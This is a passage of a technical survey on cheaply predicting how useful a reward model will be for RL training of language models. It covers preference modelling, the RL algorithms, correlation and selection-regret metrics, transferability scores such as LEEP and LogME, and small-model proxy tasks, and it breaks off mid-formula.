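# Predicting how useful a model will be for later training, with reward models as the test case

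## What reward models do and what a cheap predictor must predict

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score for how good the response is. Developers use reward models to train language models by reinforcement learning (RL), in which the language model produces responses, receives a score for each, and learns to produce responses that score well. A developer usually has several reward models to choose from, including published ones, ones trained on different data, and checkpoints (copies saved at different points of a single training run). Only a full RL run can show for certain which of them works best, but it takes a lot of compute, so developers look for measurements that predict its outcome with much less.

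### From preferences to a trained policy

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the standard recipe into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they train the language model against the reward model's scores. In this last step, the language model is called the policy, and the version it starts from is the reference policy.

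Preference data records which of two or more responses to a prompt a labeller judged better. For InstructGPT, the model described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI had contractors rank four to nine responses to each prompt. The contractors agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, so a reward model is trained on noisy data.

To turn comparisons into scores, developers usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It makes the probability that a judge prefers the chosen response $y_c$ to the rejected response $y_r$ depend only on the difference between their scores:

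$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c) - r_\theta(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $r_\theta$ the reward model with parameters $\theta$. Training minimises the average negative logarithm of this probability over the dataset:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_c,y_r)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c) - r_\theta(x,y_r)\big)\Big]$$

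When two responses have equal scores, the predicted probability that the chosen one is preferred is 0.5, and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen response scores two points higher, the probability rises to 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. If it scores two points lower, the loss is 2.13. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the probability or the loss, so a reward model's scores have no natural zero, and raw scores from two reward models are not comparable without a common scale. The loss also constrains scores only through the pairs in the dataset, and a policy in training may produce responses quite unlike the ones in those pairs.

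The policy then trains against the finished reward model. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, give the objective to maximise, which in the notation used here is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the proxy reward, the average score that the policy $\pi$ earns from the reward model. The second is a penalty on the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved from that of the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty helps to preserve what the model learned earlier and is meant to hold off over-optimisation, the stage at which proxy reward still rises while real quality falls.

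Three algorithms dominate this step. All of them sample responses, score them, and make a response more likely if it scores above some baseline. They differ mainly in the baseline:

- PPO (proximal policy optimisation) trains a second network, the value model, to predict the score. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) the value model starts as a copy of the reward model, so a candidate reward model enters the run twice.
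- RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) samples several responses to the same prompt and compares each with the average of the others.
- GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) also samples a group, subtracts the group's mean score, and divides by the group's standard deviation.

The division in GRPO affects any comparison of reward models. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that under RLOO the spread of a reward model's scores acts as a learning rate, so a reward model with widely spread scores moves the policy faster. GRPO removes that spread by rescaling the scores within each group. Unlike the other three methods, DPO (direct preference optimisation) fits the policy directly to a fixed set of preference pairs, without scoring fresh samples during training.

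### Downstream RL value

The quantity that a cheap predictor has to predict is downstream RL value: the gain in ground truth reward that a policy makes when it trains against a given reward model. Ground truth reward, $r_G$, is the quality the developer actually wants. For a reward model $r$, a starting policy $\pi_0$, an algorithm $A$ and a budget of $T$ training steps,

$$V(r;\,\pi_0, A, T) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_T}\big[r_G(x,y)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_0}\big[r_G(x,y)\big]$$

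where $\pi_T$ is the policy at the end of the run. The reward model's own scores appear nowhere on the right-hand side; they matter only through the policy they produce. Downstream RL value belongs to the whole combination of reward model, starting policy, algorithm and budget, and a change to any of them can reorder the candidates.

Razin and colleagues trained several language models from the Pythia and Llama-3.2 families against the same four public reward models, and found that the reward model that produced the largest gain depended on the starting policy. They also proved, for a simplified type of policy, that two reward models can each make training fast for one set of starting policies and arbitrarily slow for another. In their construction, each reward model gives a high score to one good response and the same low score to everything else. If a policy almost never produces the good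 response, nearly all its samples get the same score, so training has little signal for improving it.

The RL budget also matters, because reward models can rank differently early and late in training. Wang and colleagues retrained copies of one reward model so that features such as headers and bullet lists scored higher or lower, then ran RL with each copy. They ordered six of these copies by how much each changed the gap between proxy reward and ground truth reward. The order at step 200 was close to the reverse of the order at step 25, and almost all of the late change came from ground truth reward. A developer who had stopped the runs early would have chosen a copy badly. But when the same team used three reward models trained on more data, the order of those models held to step 200.

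A clean measurement therefore fixes everything except the reward model. *EnGRICH* (2026) trains four policies from the same weights with GRPO for 100 steps, using the same prompts and settings and changing only the frozen reward model. Evaluators independent of all the reward models then grade the results. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) uses a similar design with a deliberately small policy of half a billion parameters, arguing that gains must then come from the reward model's guidance and that the resulting ranking directly reflects the reward models' ability. That second claim is too strong, because the ranking holds for that small policy and, given what Razin and colleagues found, a different policy could reorder it.

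### The cost of measuring it

Even modest RL runs take hundreds of GPU-hours, according to Wang and colleagues, and teams check most changes to a reward model on short runs or not at all. Lambert cites a larger example, the open model Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, whose developers extended their best RL run by 21 days on 224 GPUs, or about 113,000 GPU-hours. That run drew its rewards from checkable answers, but most of the compute in such runs goes to the policy. Developers also have to repeat the training from scratch every time the reward model changes, as Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026) note in *PoEM*.

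One training run per candidate is rarely enough, because the results are noisy. Random seeds can noticeably change the final model, and Lambert reports that repeated evaluations of the same model vary with a standard deviation of 0.16 to 1.48 points, depending on the benchmark. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 reward models on four starting policies, with three runs for each pairing, for a total of 156 RL runs.

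Someone must then judge the trained policies. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) used human votes. They labelled training data for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with nine reward models, trained one copy on each dataset with DPO, and put the results on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between anonymous answers. They gathered 12,190 votes over six days. The starting model scored 1178 and the nine trained ones scored between 1172 and 1216, with a margin of about ten points either way. Four of the nine scored slightly below the starting model and within four points of each other, too close for the votes to rank them. Frick and colleagues tested only nine reward models because of cost, and they caution that the outcome covers only that base model and algorithm.

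Most experiments avoid human votes by simulating the ground truth. The method comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). The effects they wanted to measure were small and had to be measured many times, which required far more preference labels than they could afford to buy. They therefore used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard in place of human labellers. They had it label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and scored the policies' responses with the gold model. In such a setup, the ground truth is known exactly, takes one forward pass per response to compute, and can be measured at every step of training.

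A gold reward model has biases of its own, so a predictor may score well by tracking those biases rather than real quality. Shang and colleagues used a public reward model called ArmoRM as their gold standard. They excluded it from the candidates and repeated the analysis with a different gold model and with a GPT model as judge. The trends were similar, which is reassuring, although all these judges are models. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) used benchmarks instead. They ran PPO with 17 reward models and averaged each resulting policy's scores on nine tasks. They reported the best intermediate checkpoint across a range of settings, which gives every reward model its most favourable budget. A developer with one fixed budget may see a different ranking of reward models.

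### How to judge a predictor

Testing a predictor takes a set of reward models whose downstream RL value is already known. The researcher computes the cheap number for each and compares it with the true gains. Two kinds of correlation are in common use. Pearson correlation measures how close the relation between predicted numbers and true gains comes to a straight line. Spearman correlation ignores the sizes and compares only the two orderings. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) shows the usual procedure, with 20 reward models: convert the benchmark scores and the downstream scores into ranks, then compute Spearman's coefficient, which for $n$ candidates without ties is

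$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between candidate $i$'s two ranks. The result runs from −1 (exactly reversed) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (identical order). Kendall correlation, a close relative, counts the pairs of candidates that both orderings place the same way round.

Pearson and Spearman correlations can have opposite signs on the same data. In one experiment with six reward models, Razin and colleagues compared the gain in ground truth reward with ranking accuracy, the share of labelled comparisons in which a reward model scores the better response higher. Accuracy on the starting policy's own responses had a Pearson correlation of −0.28 with the gain and a Spearman correlation of 0.20. One of the six was an artificial reward model with perfect accuracy that trained the policy slowly. An outlier like that affects Pearson more than Spearman,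 which uses only the ranks.

A developer who means to run RL once has a narrower concern: how much is lost by trusting the predictor's top choice? Shang and colleagues measure this as regret, here called selection regret:

$$\text{regret} = 100 \cdot \frac{R_{\text{best}} - R_{\text{chosen}}}{R_{\text{best}}}$$

$R_{\text{best}}$ is the largest gain of any candidate, and $R_{\text{chosen}}$ is the gain of the candidate the predictor ranks first. Regret is 0% when the predictor picks the best candidate. It can exceed 100% when the chosen reward model makes the policy worse. In the Chatbot Arena test, the best reward model gained 38 points and the worst lost 6, so picking the worst would have given a regret of 116%.

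The predictor with the higher correlation can also have the higher regret. Suppose five reward models, A to E, have the true gains below. Predictor P ranks them C, A, B, D, E, and predictor Q ranks them A, E, D, C, B.

| Reward model | True gain | True rank | Rank by P | Rank by Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 0.48 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| C | 0.30 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| D | 0.20 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
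| E | 0.10 | 5 | 5 | 2 |

For P, the squared rank differences are 1, 1, 4, 0 and 0, which sum to 6, so $\rho = 1 - 36/120 = 0.7$. But P ranks C first, so its regret is $100(0.50-0.30)/0.50 = 40\%$. For Q, the squared differences are 0, 9, 1, 1 and 9, which sum to 20, so $\rho = 1 - 120/120 = 0$. But Q ranks A first, so its regret is 0%.

P has a respectable correlation, but a developer who followed it would do slightly worse than one who chose at random, since the average gain of the five reward models is 0.316 and the expected regret of a random pick is about 37%. P is still the more useful predictor for a developer who can do two training runs, because its top two include A. Q's zero regret may be luck, since a random ordering puts A first one time in five. A correlation of 0.7 is also weak evidence with so few candidates, because 14 of the 120 possible orderings of five items reach it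 or better. A predictor that only swapped A and B would have a regret of 4%, a difference that could easily be smaller than the noise between training runs. A convincing test needs many reward models, more than one starting policy and repeated runs, and should report both correlation and regret.

### The available predictors

Machine learning has three general families of predictors that need little compute. Transferability scores come from a pretrained model's outputs on a new task, before any fine-tuning. Proxy tasks replace the full run with a smaller model, an easier task or a benchmark. Learning-curve methods begin the real run, stop it early and extrapolate. For reward models, researchers also use ranking accuracy, best-of-N sampling (drawing N responses and keeping the one the reward model scores highest), the spread of scores over a policy's own responses, and distances between reward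 functions. Hamidieh and colleagues approximate the trained policy by combining policies already trained with RL on other rewards.

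## Scoring a pretrained model's features without fine-tuning it

Transferability estimation comes from computer vision, where developers often adapt a model trained on a large image collection to a smaller task of their own. Given several candidate models and a labelled dataset for the new task (the target), the developer runs every example through each candidate once, without changing its weights, then computes a score from the outputs and labels and ranks the candidates by score. This ranking should match the candidates' ranking by performance on the target after fine-tuning.

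An image classifier has a feature extractor, which turns an image into a vector of numbers called features, and a head, usually a single layer, which turns the features into class probabilities. To adapt the classifier to a new task, a developer can retrain only the head or fine-tune the whole network. Transferability scores use either the original head's probabilities or the features.

### LEEP and NCE

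Nguyen, Hassner and colleagues (2020), in *LEEP*, use the old head's probabilities, even when the old classes have nothing to do with the new ones. LEEP stands for log expected empirical prediction, and the computation has three steps:

1. Run each target example $x_i$ through the source model and record the probability $p_z(x_i)$ of every source class $z$.
2. Estimate how often each target label $y$ goes with each source class:

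$$\hat P(y,z) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i:\,y_i=y} p_z(x_i), \qquad \hat P(y\mid z) = \frac{\hat P(y,z)}{\sum_{y'}\hat P(y',z)}$$

3. Use these estimates to predict each example's label, and average the log probability of the correct labels:

$$\text{LEEP} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\Big(\sum_z \hat P(y_i\mid z)\,p_z(x_i)\Big)$$

Suppose an animal classifier labels most photographs of trucks "tortoise" and most of kites "eagle". The labels are wrong, but they separate trucks from kites, and the second step learns to map "tortoise" to truck and "eagle" to kite.

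Suppose a source model with two classes is applied to four target examples, two with label A and two with label B. It gives the two A examples probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7 for class 1, and 0.1 and 0.3 for class 2. The joint probability of label A is therefore (0.9 + 0.7)/4 = 0.4 with class 1 and (0.1 + 0.3)/4 = 0.1 with class 2. For label B, the joint probabilities are 0.1 with class 1 and 0.4 with class 2. Each class has a total probability of 0.5, so the probability of label A given class 1 is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, and the probability of label B given class 2 is also 0.8.

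| Label | Source probabilities | Probability given to the correct label | Log |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 | −0.301 |
| A | (0.7, 0.3) | 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62 | −0.478 |
| B | (0.2, 0.8) | 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68 | −0.386 |
| B | (0.2, 0.8) | 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68 | −0.386 |

The average is about −0.388. A predictor that gave each label a probability of 0.5 would score −0.693, and a perfect one would score 0.

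Nguyen and colleagues prove that LEEP never exceeds the average log-likelihood of the best retrained head on the same data, provided the allowed heads include the LEEP predictor. LEEP is therefore a conservative estimate of how well a retrained head can perform on the frozen features. The proof doesn't cover full fine-tuning, which changes the features.

NCE (negative conditional entropy), a slightly older measure, keeps only the source model's most probable class for each example. It then measures how uncertain the target label remains once that class is known:

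$$\text{NCE} = \sum_{y,z}\hat P(y,z)\log \hat P(y\mid z)$$

with the probabilities now counted from the single most probable classes. In the example above, the top class settles the label every time, so NCE takes its highest possible value, 0. LEEP is lower because it also counts the source model's hesitation.

### H-score and LogME

H-score, which Bao and colleagues introduced in 2019, ignores the old head and works on the features $f(x)$. It compares two covariance matrices, which describe how a set of vectors spreads out:

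$$H(f) = \operatorname{tr}\Big(\operatorname{cov}\big(f(X)\big)^{-1}\operatorname{cov}\big(\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid Y]\big)\Big)$$

The H-score uses two covariances, one of the features themselves and one of their averages within each target class. It is high when the class averages lie far apart compared with the overall spread of the features. Inverting the feature covariance also keeps features that repeat each other from counting twice. With a single feature, the H-score is the variance between classes divided by the total variance. In the example above, if the probability of class 1 is the only feature, the class averages are 0.8 and 0.2, the variance between classes is 0.09, and the total variance is 0.095. The H-score is then about 0.95, out of a possible 1.

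LogME (logarithm of maximum evidence) starts from the usual practice of putting a new linear head on a pretrained model. With many features, the best-fitting head may fit noise, so You, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *LogME*, average over all possible heads. They assume that the head's weights $w$ come from a normal distribution with variance $1/\alpha$, and that the labels $y$ equal the head's output plus noise with variance $1/\beta$. The evidence is the probability of the labels with the weights averaged out:

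$$p(y\mid F,\alpha,\beta) = \int p(w\mid\alpha)\,p(y\mid F,w,\beta)\,dw$$

where $F$ is the matrix of features, with one row for each of the $n$ examples and one column for each of the $D$ features. The integral has an exact solution. With $A=\alpha I+\beta F^\top F$ and $m=\beta A^{-1}F^\top y$, its logarithm is

$$\mathcal{L}(\alpha,\beta)=\tfrac{n}{2}\log\beta+\tfrac{D}{2}\log\alpha-\tfrac{n}{2}\log 2\pi-\tfrac{\beta}{2}\lVert Fm-y\rVert^2-\tfrac{\alpha}{2}m^\top m-\tfrac12\log|A|$$

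The squared error rewards features that fit the labels. The $m^\top m$ term penalises a fit that needs large weights, and the last term penalises one that works only for a narrow range of weights. The algorithm adjusts $\alpha$ and $\beta$ in turn until the evidence stops rising, then divides the result by $n$. The adjustment took no more than three rounds in experiments by You and colleagues. For a task with several classes, the algorithm treats each class as a separate 0-or-1 target and averages the results.

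LogME needs only a model's features, so it also works for regression tasks and for models without a classification head. These include pretrained language models, which LEEP and NCE can't score.

### The original tests

In the first tests of LEEP, Nguyen and colleagues built 200 target tasks for each of two source models. Each task used between 2 and 100 randomly drawn classes of CIFAR100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. LEEP's Pearson correlation with final accuracy was above 0.94 for both models, whether they retrained only the head or fine-tuned everything. On small tasks, with five classes of 50 images each, the correlation after fine-tuning was 0.76 for one source model and 0.40 for the other. LEEP beat H-score in 16 of 23 settings. H-score showed no significant correlation in 11 settings but did much better than LEEP in a few others, including one where its correlation was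 0.90 and LEEP's was 0.60.

These experiments rank tasks for a single model. Nguyen and colleagues also tested the ranking a developer needs, of different models on the same task, using nine models trained on ImageNet, a much larger image collection. LEEP predicted the models' accuracy on CIFAR100 well when only a new head was trained, but none of the scores predicted it well after full fine-tuning. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that fine-tuned accuracy depends on a network's architecture and size, which the scores leave out.

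Kaichao You and colleagues used LogME to score ten ImageNet models on nine image datasets and compared the scores with fine-tuned accuracy. They measured agreement with a version of Kendall correlation that gives more weight to pairs involving the best models. Most of LogME's correlations were 0.7 or 0.8, the lowest was around 0.5, and they were consistently higher than LEEP's. Scoring one image model took 50 seconds, while fine-tuning it with a search over training settings took 161,000 seconds, about 3,200 times as long. The speed-up for a language model was smaller, at 86 times, because extracting the features is itself slow.

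They also scored eight pretrained language models on seven text classification tasks, and LogME ranked the models perfectly on three of the tasks. But fine-tuned results were missing for many models, and the figures that Singh, Hess and Vanschoren (2025) reprint in *How NOT to benchmark your SITE metric* show that each perfect ranking covered only four models. A random ordering of four models is correct one time in 24, so this is weaker evidence than it sounds.

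### How much the results depend on the set-up

By 2022, published comparisons contradicted each other, with LogME beating LEEP in one paper and losing to it in another. In *How stable are Transferability Metrics evaluations?*, Agostinelli, Pándy and colleagues (2022) looked for the cause by varying the pool of candidate models, the target dataset and the measure of success. Their first scenario used 17 image segmentation models, which label every pixel, each trained on a different dataset. They used each dataset in turn as the target and formed every possible pool of 11 from the 16 remaining models. The second scenario used 19 architectures and nine classification datasets. With four measures of success, the two scenarios give 715,000 experiments. The experiments reuse the same few dozen models, so their number exaggerates the amount of evidence, but they do isolate the effect of changing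 one choice.

In each experiment, Agostinelli and colleagues ranked the transferability scores from best to worst. They then computed the Kendall correlation between the rankings from each pair of experiments that differed in a single choice. A value of 1 would mean the choice never affects which score looks best.

| What changes | Segmentation | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Target dataset | 0.23 | 0.62 |
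| Measure of success | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| Pool of candidates | 0.60 | 0.80 |

The best scoring method overall also changed between scenarios. LogME was best in 56% of the segmentation experiments but only 17% of the classification ones. N-LEEP, a variant of LEEP that replaces the old head's classes with clusters of features, was best in 73% of the classification experiments and 4% of the segmentation ones.

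The same study undermines LEEP's early correlations above 0.94. Tasks with more classes are harder, and LEEP tends to be lower for them whatever the model. Agostinelli and colleagues repeated the experiment with randomly drawn classes on four datasets and added a baseline that only counts the classes. The average weighted Kendall correlation was 0.876 for LEEP and 0.866 for the class count. When every task had the same number of classes, LEEP's correlation fell to 0.424, while LogME's rose from −0.781 to 0.462. Most of LEEP's high correlation in this set-up therefore came from differences in the number of classes.

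Singh and colleagues found a similar shortcut in the standard test for choosing between models. Its 11 candidates are mostly large and small versions of two network families, and the large ones nearly always perform best. A fixed ranking, based mainly on size and identical for every dataset, had an average weighted Kendall correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.57 for LogME and 0.55 each for H-score and N-LEEP. The comparison is a little unfair because they knew which models usually performed best when they chose the ranking. Their other result doesn't have this problem. When they removed the largest versions, leaving models closer in size, every score's correlation fell below 0.6 on all but two datasets.

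The gap between two models' scores doesn't show how much their accuracy will differ. On a dataset of pet photographs, a LogME difference of 0.09 could correspond to an accuracy gap of 0.5 points or 2.5 points. A developer therefore can't tell from the scores whether two candidates are close enough to need a real training run.

Later overviews are no more encouraging. *Understanding Knowledge Transferability for Transfer Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports little consensus about which score is most reliable, and *Benchmarking Transferability* (Kazemi, Rezvani and Baktashmotlagh, 2025) describes the reliability of existing scores as inconclusive. The scores may do better when candidates share an architecture and differ only in their training data. In *Assessing the Value of Transfer Learning Metrics for RF Domain Adaptation*, Wong, McPherson and Michaels (2022) trained one architecture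 on radio signals with different noise levels and frequency offsets, and both LEEP and LogME correlated strongly with accuracy after transfer.

### Choosing a language model to fine-tune

Language models that generate text are a poor fit for these scores, because a prompt has many acceptable answers and no fixed list of labels. Lin, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Selecting Large Language Model to Fine-tune via Rectified Scaling Law*, give this as a reason to predict the fine-tuned loss instead. They fine-tune each candidate on small subsets of the data and fit a curve, which costs more than a forward pass but much less than a full run. Their rectified scaling law for the loss after fine-tuning on $D$ examples is

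$$\hat L(D) = \frac{B}{D_l + D^{\beta}} + E$$

$E$ is the loss the model would reach with unlimited data, $\beta$ sets how fast it learns, and $B$ scales the starting loss. The new term, $D_l$, stands for what the model already learned about the task in pretraining. While $D^\beta$ is small compared with $D_l$, extra data barely lowers the loss. With more data, the loss falls along a roughly straight line on logarithmic axes, as earlier scaling laws describe.

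The slow early phase can make small trials misleading. Suppose two models both have $\beta=0.5$. The first has $B=100$, $D_l=100$ and $E=1$, and the second has $B=30$, $D_l=50$ and $E=1.2$. After 10,000 examples their losses are 1.50 and 1.40, so the second looks better. After a million, their losses are 1.09 and 1.23, so the first is better. Lin and colleagues saw such a reversal with real models. A model with 124 million parameters was the best of its group after full fine-tuning but did badly on small subsets.

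Lin and colleagues' selection method, Accept then Stop, fine-tunes a model on the largest subset the budget allows, then on half of it, then on a quarter, and so on. It fits a straight line to the logarithms of data size and loss, stops when a new point falls too far off the line (a sign of the early phase, in which loss falls slowly), and extends the line to the full dataset. They tested it with 30 models of 100 million to 7 billion parameters on instruction following, translation and summarisation. With 1/512 of the data, the Pearson correlations between its predictions and the true results were 0.46, 0.62 and 0.91. The correlations were −0.21, 0.36 and −0.24 for the number of parameters, and −0.11, 0.07 and −0.49 for performance before any fine-tuning.

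The advantage is smaller if the developer only needs one good model. Lin and colleagues also report where the chosen model falls between the worst candidate (0%) and the best (100%). For instruction following, Accept then Stop reached 93% with 1/512 of the data, despite its correlation of 0.46. But picking the model with the lowest loss on the subset also reached 93% once the subset was 1/64 of the data, and for translation it reached 99% at every budget. Correlation and selection regret also diverged in the worked example with five reward models. *Good Rankings, Poor Choices?* (2026) also evaluates selection methods for vision-language models by how far the chosen model falls short of the best candidate, whereas earlier work mainly measured agreement between rankings.

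*LENSLLM* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaces $D_l$ with a term computed from the model's gradients during the small trials. Its correlations on three datasets are 0.78 to 0.86, slightly higher than the rectified law's 0.75 to 0.84, and it uses as little as 11.5% of the compute needed to fine-tune every candidate in full. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) returns to scoring before training. It uses sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's internal activity into many separate features, to identify which features fine-tuning will shift and how strongly these relate to other subject areas. The resulting score has a Pearson correlation above 0.7 with the actual changes in performance, but it forecasts how fine-tuning will affect a model in different areas, not which model to choose.

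### Choosing a base for a reward model

A reward model usually starts as a language model with a new linear head that outputs a single number, so choosing the base model is an ordinary transfer problem. Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, measured how much this choice matters. They turned 40 chat models with 0.5 to 10.3 billion parameters into reward models using the same preference data, then tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 comparisons scored by ranking accuracy. Within each size group, the best base beat the usual choice, a Llama-3 model, by 3% to 14%. Models from the Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2 families were reliably better.

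The experiments took about 4,500 GPU-hours, so Ahrabian and colleagues looked for a way to predict the best models from published benchmark results. Several of the 33 benchmarks they tried had Pearson and Spearman correlations of at least 0.8 with RewardBench, but the top five models on those benchmarks overlapped little with the top five on RewardBench. A regression on the number of parameters and four benchmarks (two for coding, one for safety and one for following instructions) improved the overlap by 18% on average, for lists of five to ten models. They fitted the final regression to all 40 models and tested it on the same 40, so the gain is probably smaller for new models.

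The result also depends on which training stage of the base model a developer starts from. Starting from the raw Llama-3.1-8B gave a RewardBench score of 72.9. The Tulu 3 version of the same model, after supervised fine-tuning on example answers, gave 84.2. Further training with DPO lowered the score to 81.6, and RL on checkable answers then lowered it to 80.2, four points below the supervised fine-tuned version.

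Ahrabian and colleagues didn't compute LEEP, H-score or LogME, but LogME would be easy to apply here. One of their two training recipes fits a linear layer to human ratings by squared error, which is close to what LogME assumes. For preference pairs, the difference between the scores a linear head gives two responses equals the head applied to the difference between their features. A developer could therefore put the responses in each pair in random order, label the pair +1 or −1 depending on which response was preferred, and compute LogME on the feature differences. At best this would predict ranking accuracy, and a reward model with high ranking accuracy can still be poor for RL.

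No study appears to have tested any of these transferability scores against the results of RL. Lin and colleagues leave for future work even the extension of their scaling law to training from human feedback. There is also reason to expect a weak connection, because a transferability score estimates how well a model can learn from labels, whereas in RL the reward model is no longer learning and is used to train the policy. None of the scores takes the policy as an input, although how well a reward model trains a policy depends partly on the policy itself, as Razin and colleagues' experiments showed, and partly on whether the two models come from the same family.

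Two reward models built on the same base but trained on different data get the same LogME if the developer scores the base. Scoring the finished reward models' features would give them different scores, but would still leave out the head. If a developer multiplies the head's weights by ten, every reward becomes ten times larger, but the features, H-score and LogME don't change. Under RLOO, where the spread of rewards acts as a learning rate, the original and scaled models could train the policy very differently.

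## Small models and easier tasks as stand-ins for the full run

Unlike transferability scores, which require no training, a proxy task involves training but uses less compute than the full run. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) lists three things a researcher can replace to save compute: the model (1 billion parameters instead of 90 billion), the treatment (fine-tuning on mathematical text instead of pretraining on it) and the outcome (loss on held-out text instead of performance on a task). For reward models, the obvious proxy is a smaller policy. A developer would train a small language model against each candidate reward model, then use the one that gives the best result to train the large language model.

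A small model will usually score lower than a large one, and this does no harm as long as the candidates stay in the same order. If candidate $i$ scores $p_i$ in the proxy and $t_i$ in the full run, a perfect proxy satisfies

$$\operatorname{sign}(p_i-p_j)=\operatorname{sign}(t_i-t_j)$$

for every pair of candidates. Suppose three candidates score 60, 61 and 75 in full training. Proxy scores of 20, 25 and 30 are perfect, while proxy scores of 61, 60 and 75 are much closer to the true values but get one of the three pairs wrong. The share of pairs in the right order is called decision accuracy. Without ties it equals $(1+\tau)/2$, where $\tau$ is the Kendall correlation, so guessing gives 50% and a $\tau$ of 0.6 gives 80%.

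### How researchers choose a proxy

Proxies became common in neural architecture search, the automatic design of networks. *Efficient Evaluation Methods for Neural Architecture Search* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2023) reports that a search may have to train thousands of candidate designs, and that one early search used 800 GPUs for 28 days. To save time, researchers shrank each candidate, trained it on less data, or trained it for fewer epochs (passes over the data).

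Some of these shortcuts preserve the ranking of models better than others. In *EcoNAS*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2020) trained 50 randomly generated image classifiers in full and then under settings that used less compute, and compared the rankings by Spearman correlation. For the same number of training steps, using all the data for fewer epochs worked better than using part of the data for more epochs. Making the networks narrower was more reliable than shrinking the images, and often raised the correlation, perhaps because narrower networks overfit less. Some settings that used very little compute ranked the networks well, while the proxies in two well-known search methods did worse, so the amount of compute a proxy uses is a poor guide to its quality.

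Later work automated the choice of proxy. *Accel-NASBench* (2024) describes a search for training settings that use less compute but give nearly the same ranking of a sample of networks as full training. The chosen settings used 5.6 times less compute. Their rankings had a Kendall correlation with full training of 0.94 in the search and 0.926 in validation, where about 96% of pairs were in the right order. In *Generic Neural Architecture Search via Regression* (2021), a proxy task tuned on one family of designs generally worked well on others.

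The same method could find a proxy for reward models, but it needs true results for a sample of candidates. A sample of ten reward models requires ten full RL runs before the proxy saves any, so the method is worthwhile only for a developer who will choose between reward models many times.

### Choosing pretraining data with small models

The most thorough test of small models as proxies concerns pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained 1,050 models, one for each combination of 25 text collections, 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three random seeds. They took the 1-billion-parameter models' average accuracy on ten multiple-choice benchmarks as the true result, then measured how often smaller models ranked two collections in the same order.

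Models with 150 million parameters put about 80% of the 300 pairs in the right order. Each model trained on 100 tokens (word pieces) per parameter, so compute grows with the square of model size, and a run at 150 million parameters takes roughly 2% of the compute of a run at 1 billion. That is good accuracy for so little compute, but about 60 pairs are still in the wrong order.

Some of these errors come from noise between runs. Suppose two collections truly differ by one point on the small models, and repeated runs on each have a standard deviation of one point. A single run on each then gives the right order about 76% of the time, and averaging three runs on each raises this to 89%. Even at 1 billion parameters, Magnusson and colleagues saw standard deviations of up to two points for some collections. Benchmarks predicted the order best when repeated runs agreed closely or when the collections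 produced widely different scores.

Other errors come from crossovers, in which one collection is better for small models and another for large ones. A ranking at a single size can't predict a crossover. A curve fitted through several sizes could in principle, but Magnusson and colleagues tried eight ways of fitting one, and none gave better decisions than single-size rankings for the same compute.

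Changing the measurement sometimes helped more than adding compute. Small models fail most coding problems, so ranking the collections by the models' accuracy worked hardly better than chance. Magnusson and colleagues instead ranked them by the probability that a model gave to the correct answer, which raised decision accuracy on two coding benchmarks to about 80%. The change made no difference on two mathematics benchmarks. Plain accuracy tended to become the better predictor as the small models approached the target size.

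### How fixed settings can reverse a ranking

At each size, Magnusson and colleagues used the same training settings for every collection. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, argue that this apparently fair comparison answers the wrong question. A team that adopts a dataset will tune the settings to suit it, so the best dataset is the one with the lowest loss after tuning:

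$$i^* = \arg\min_i\; \min_{\lambda}\; \ell_{\text{val}}\big(\theta(D_i;\lambda)\big)$$

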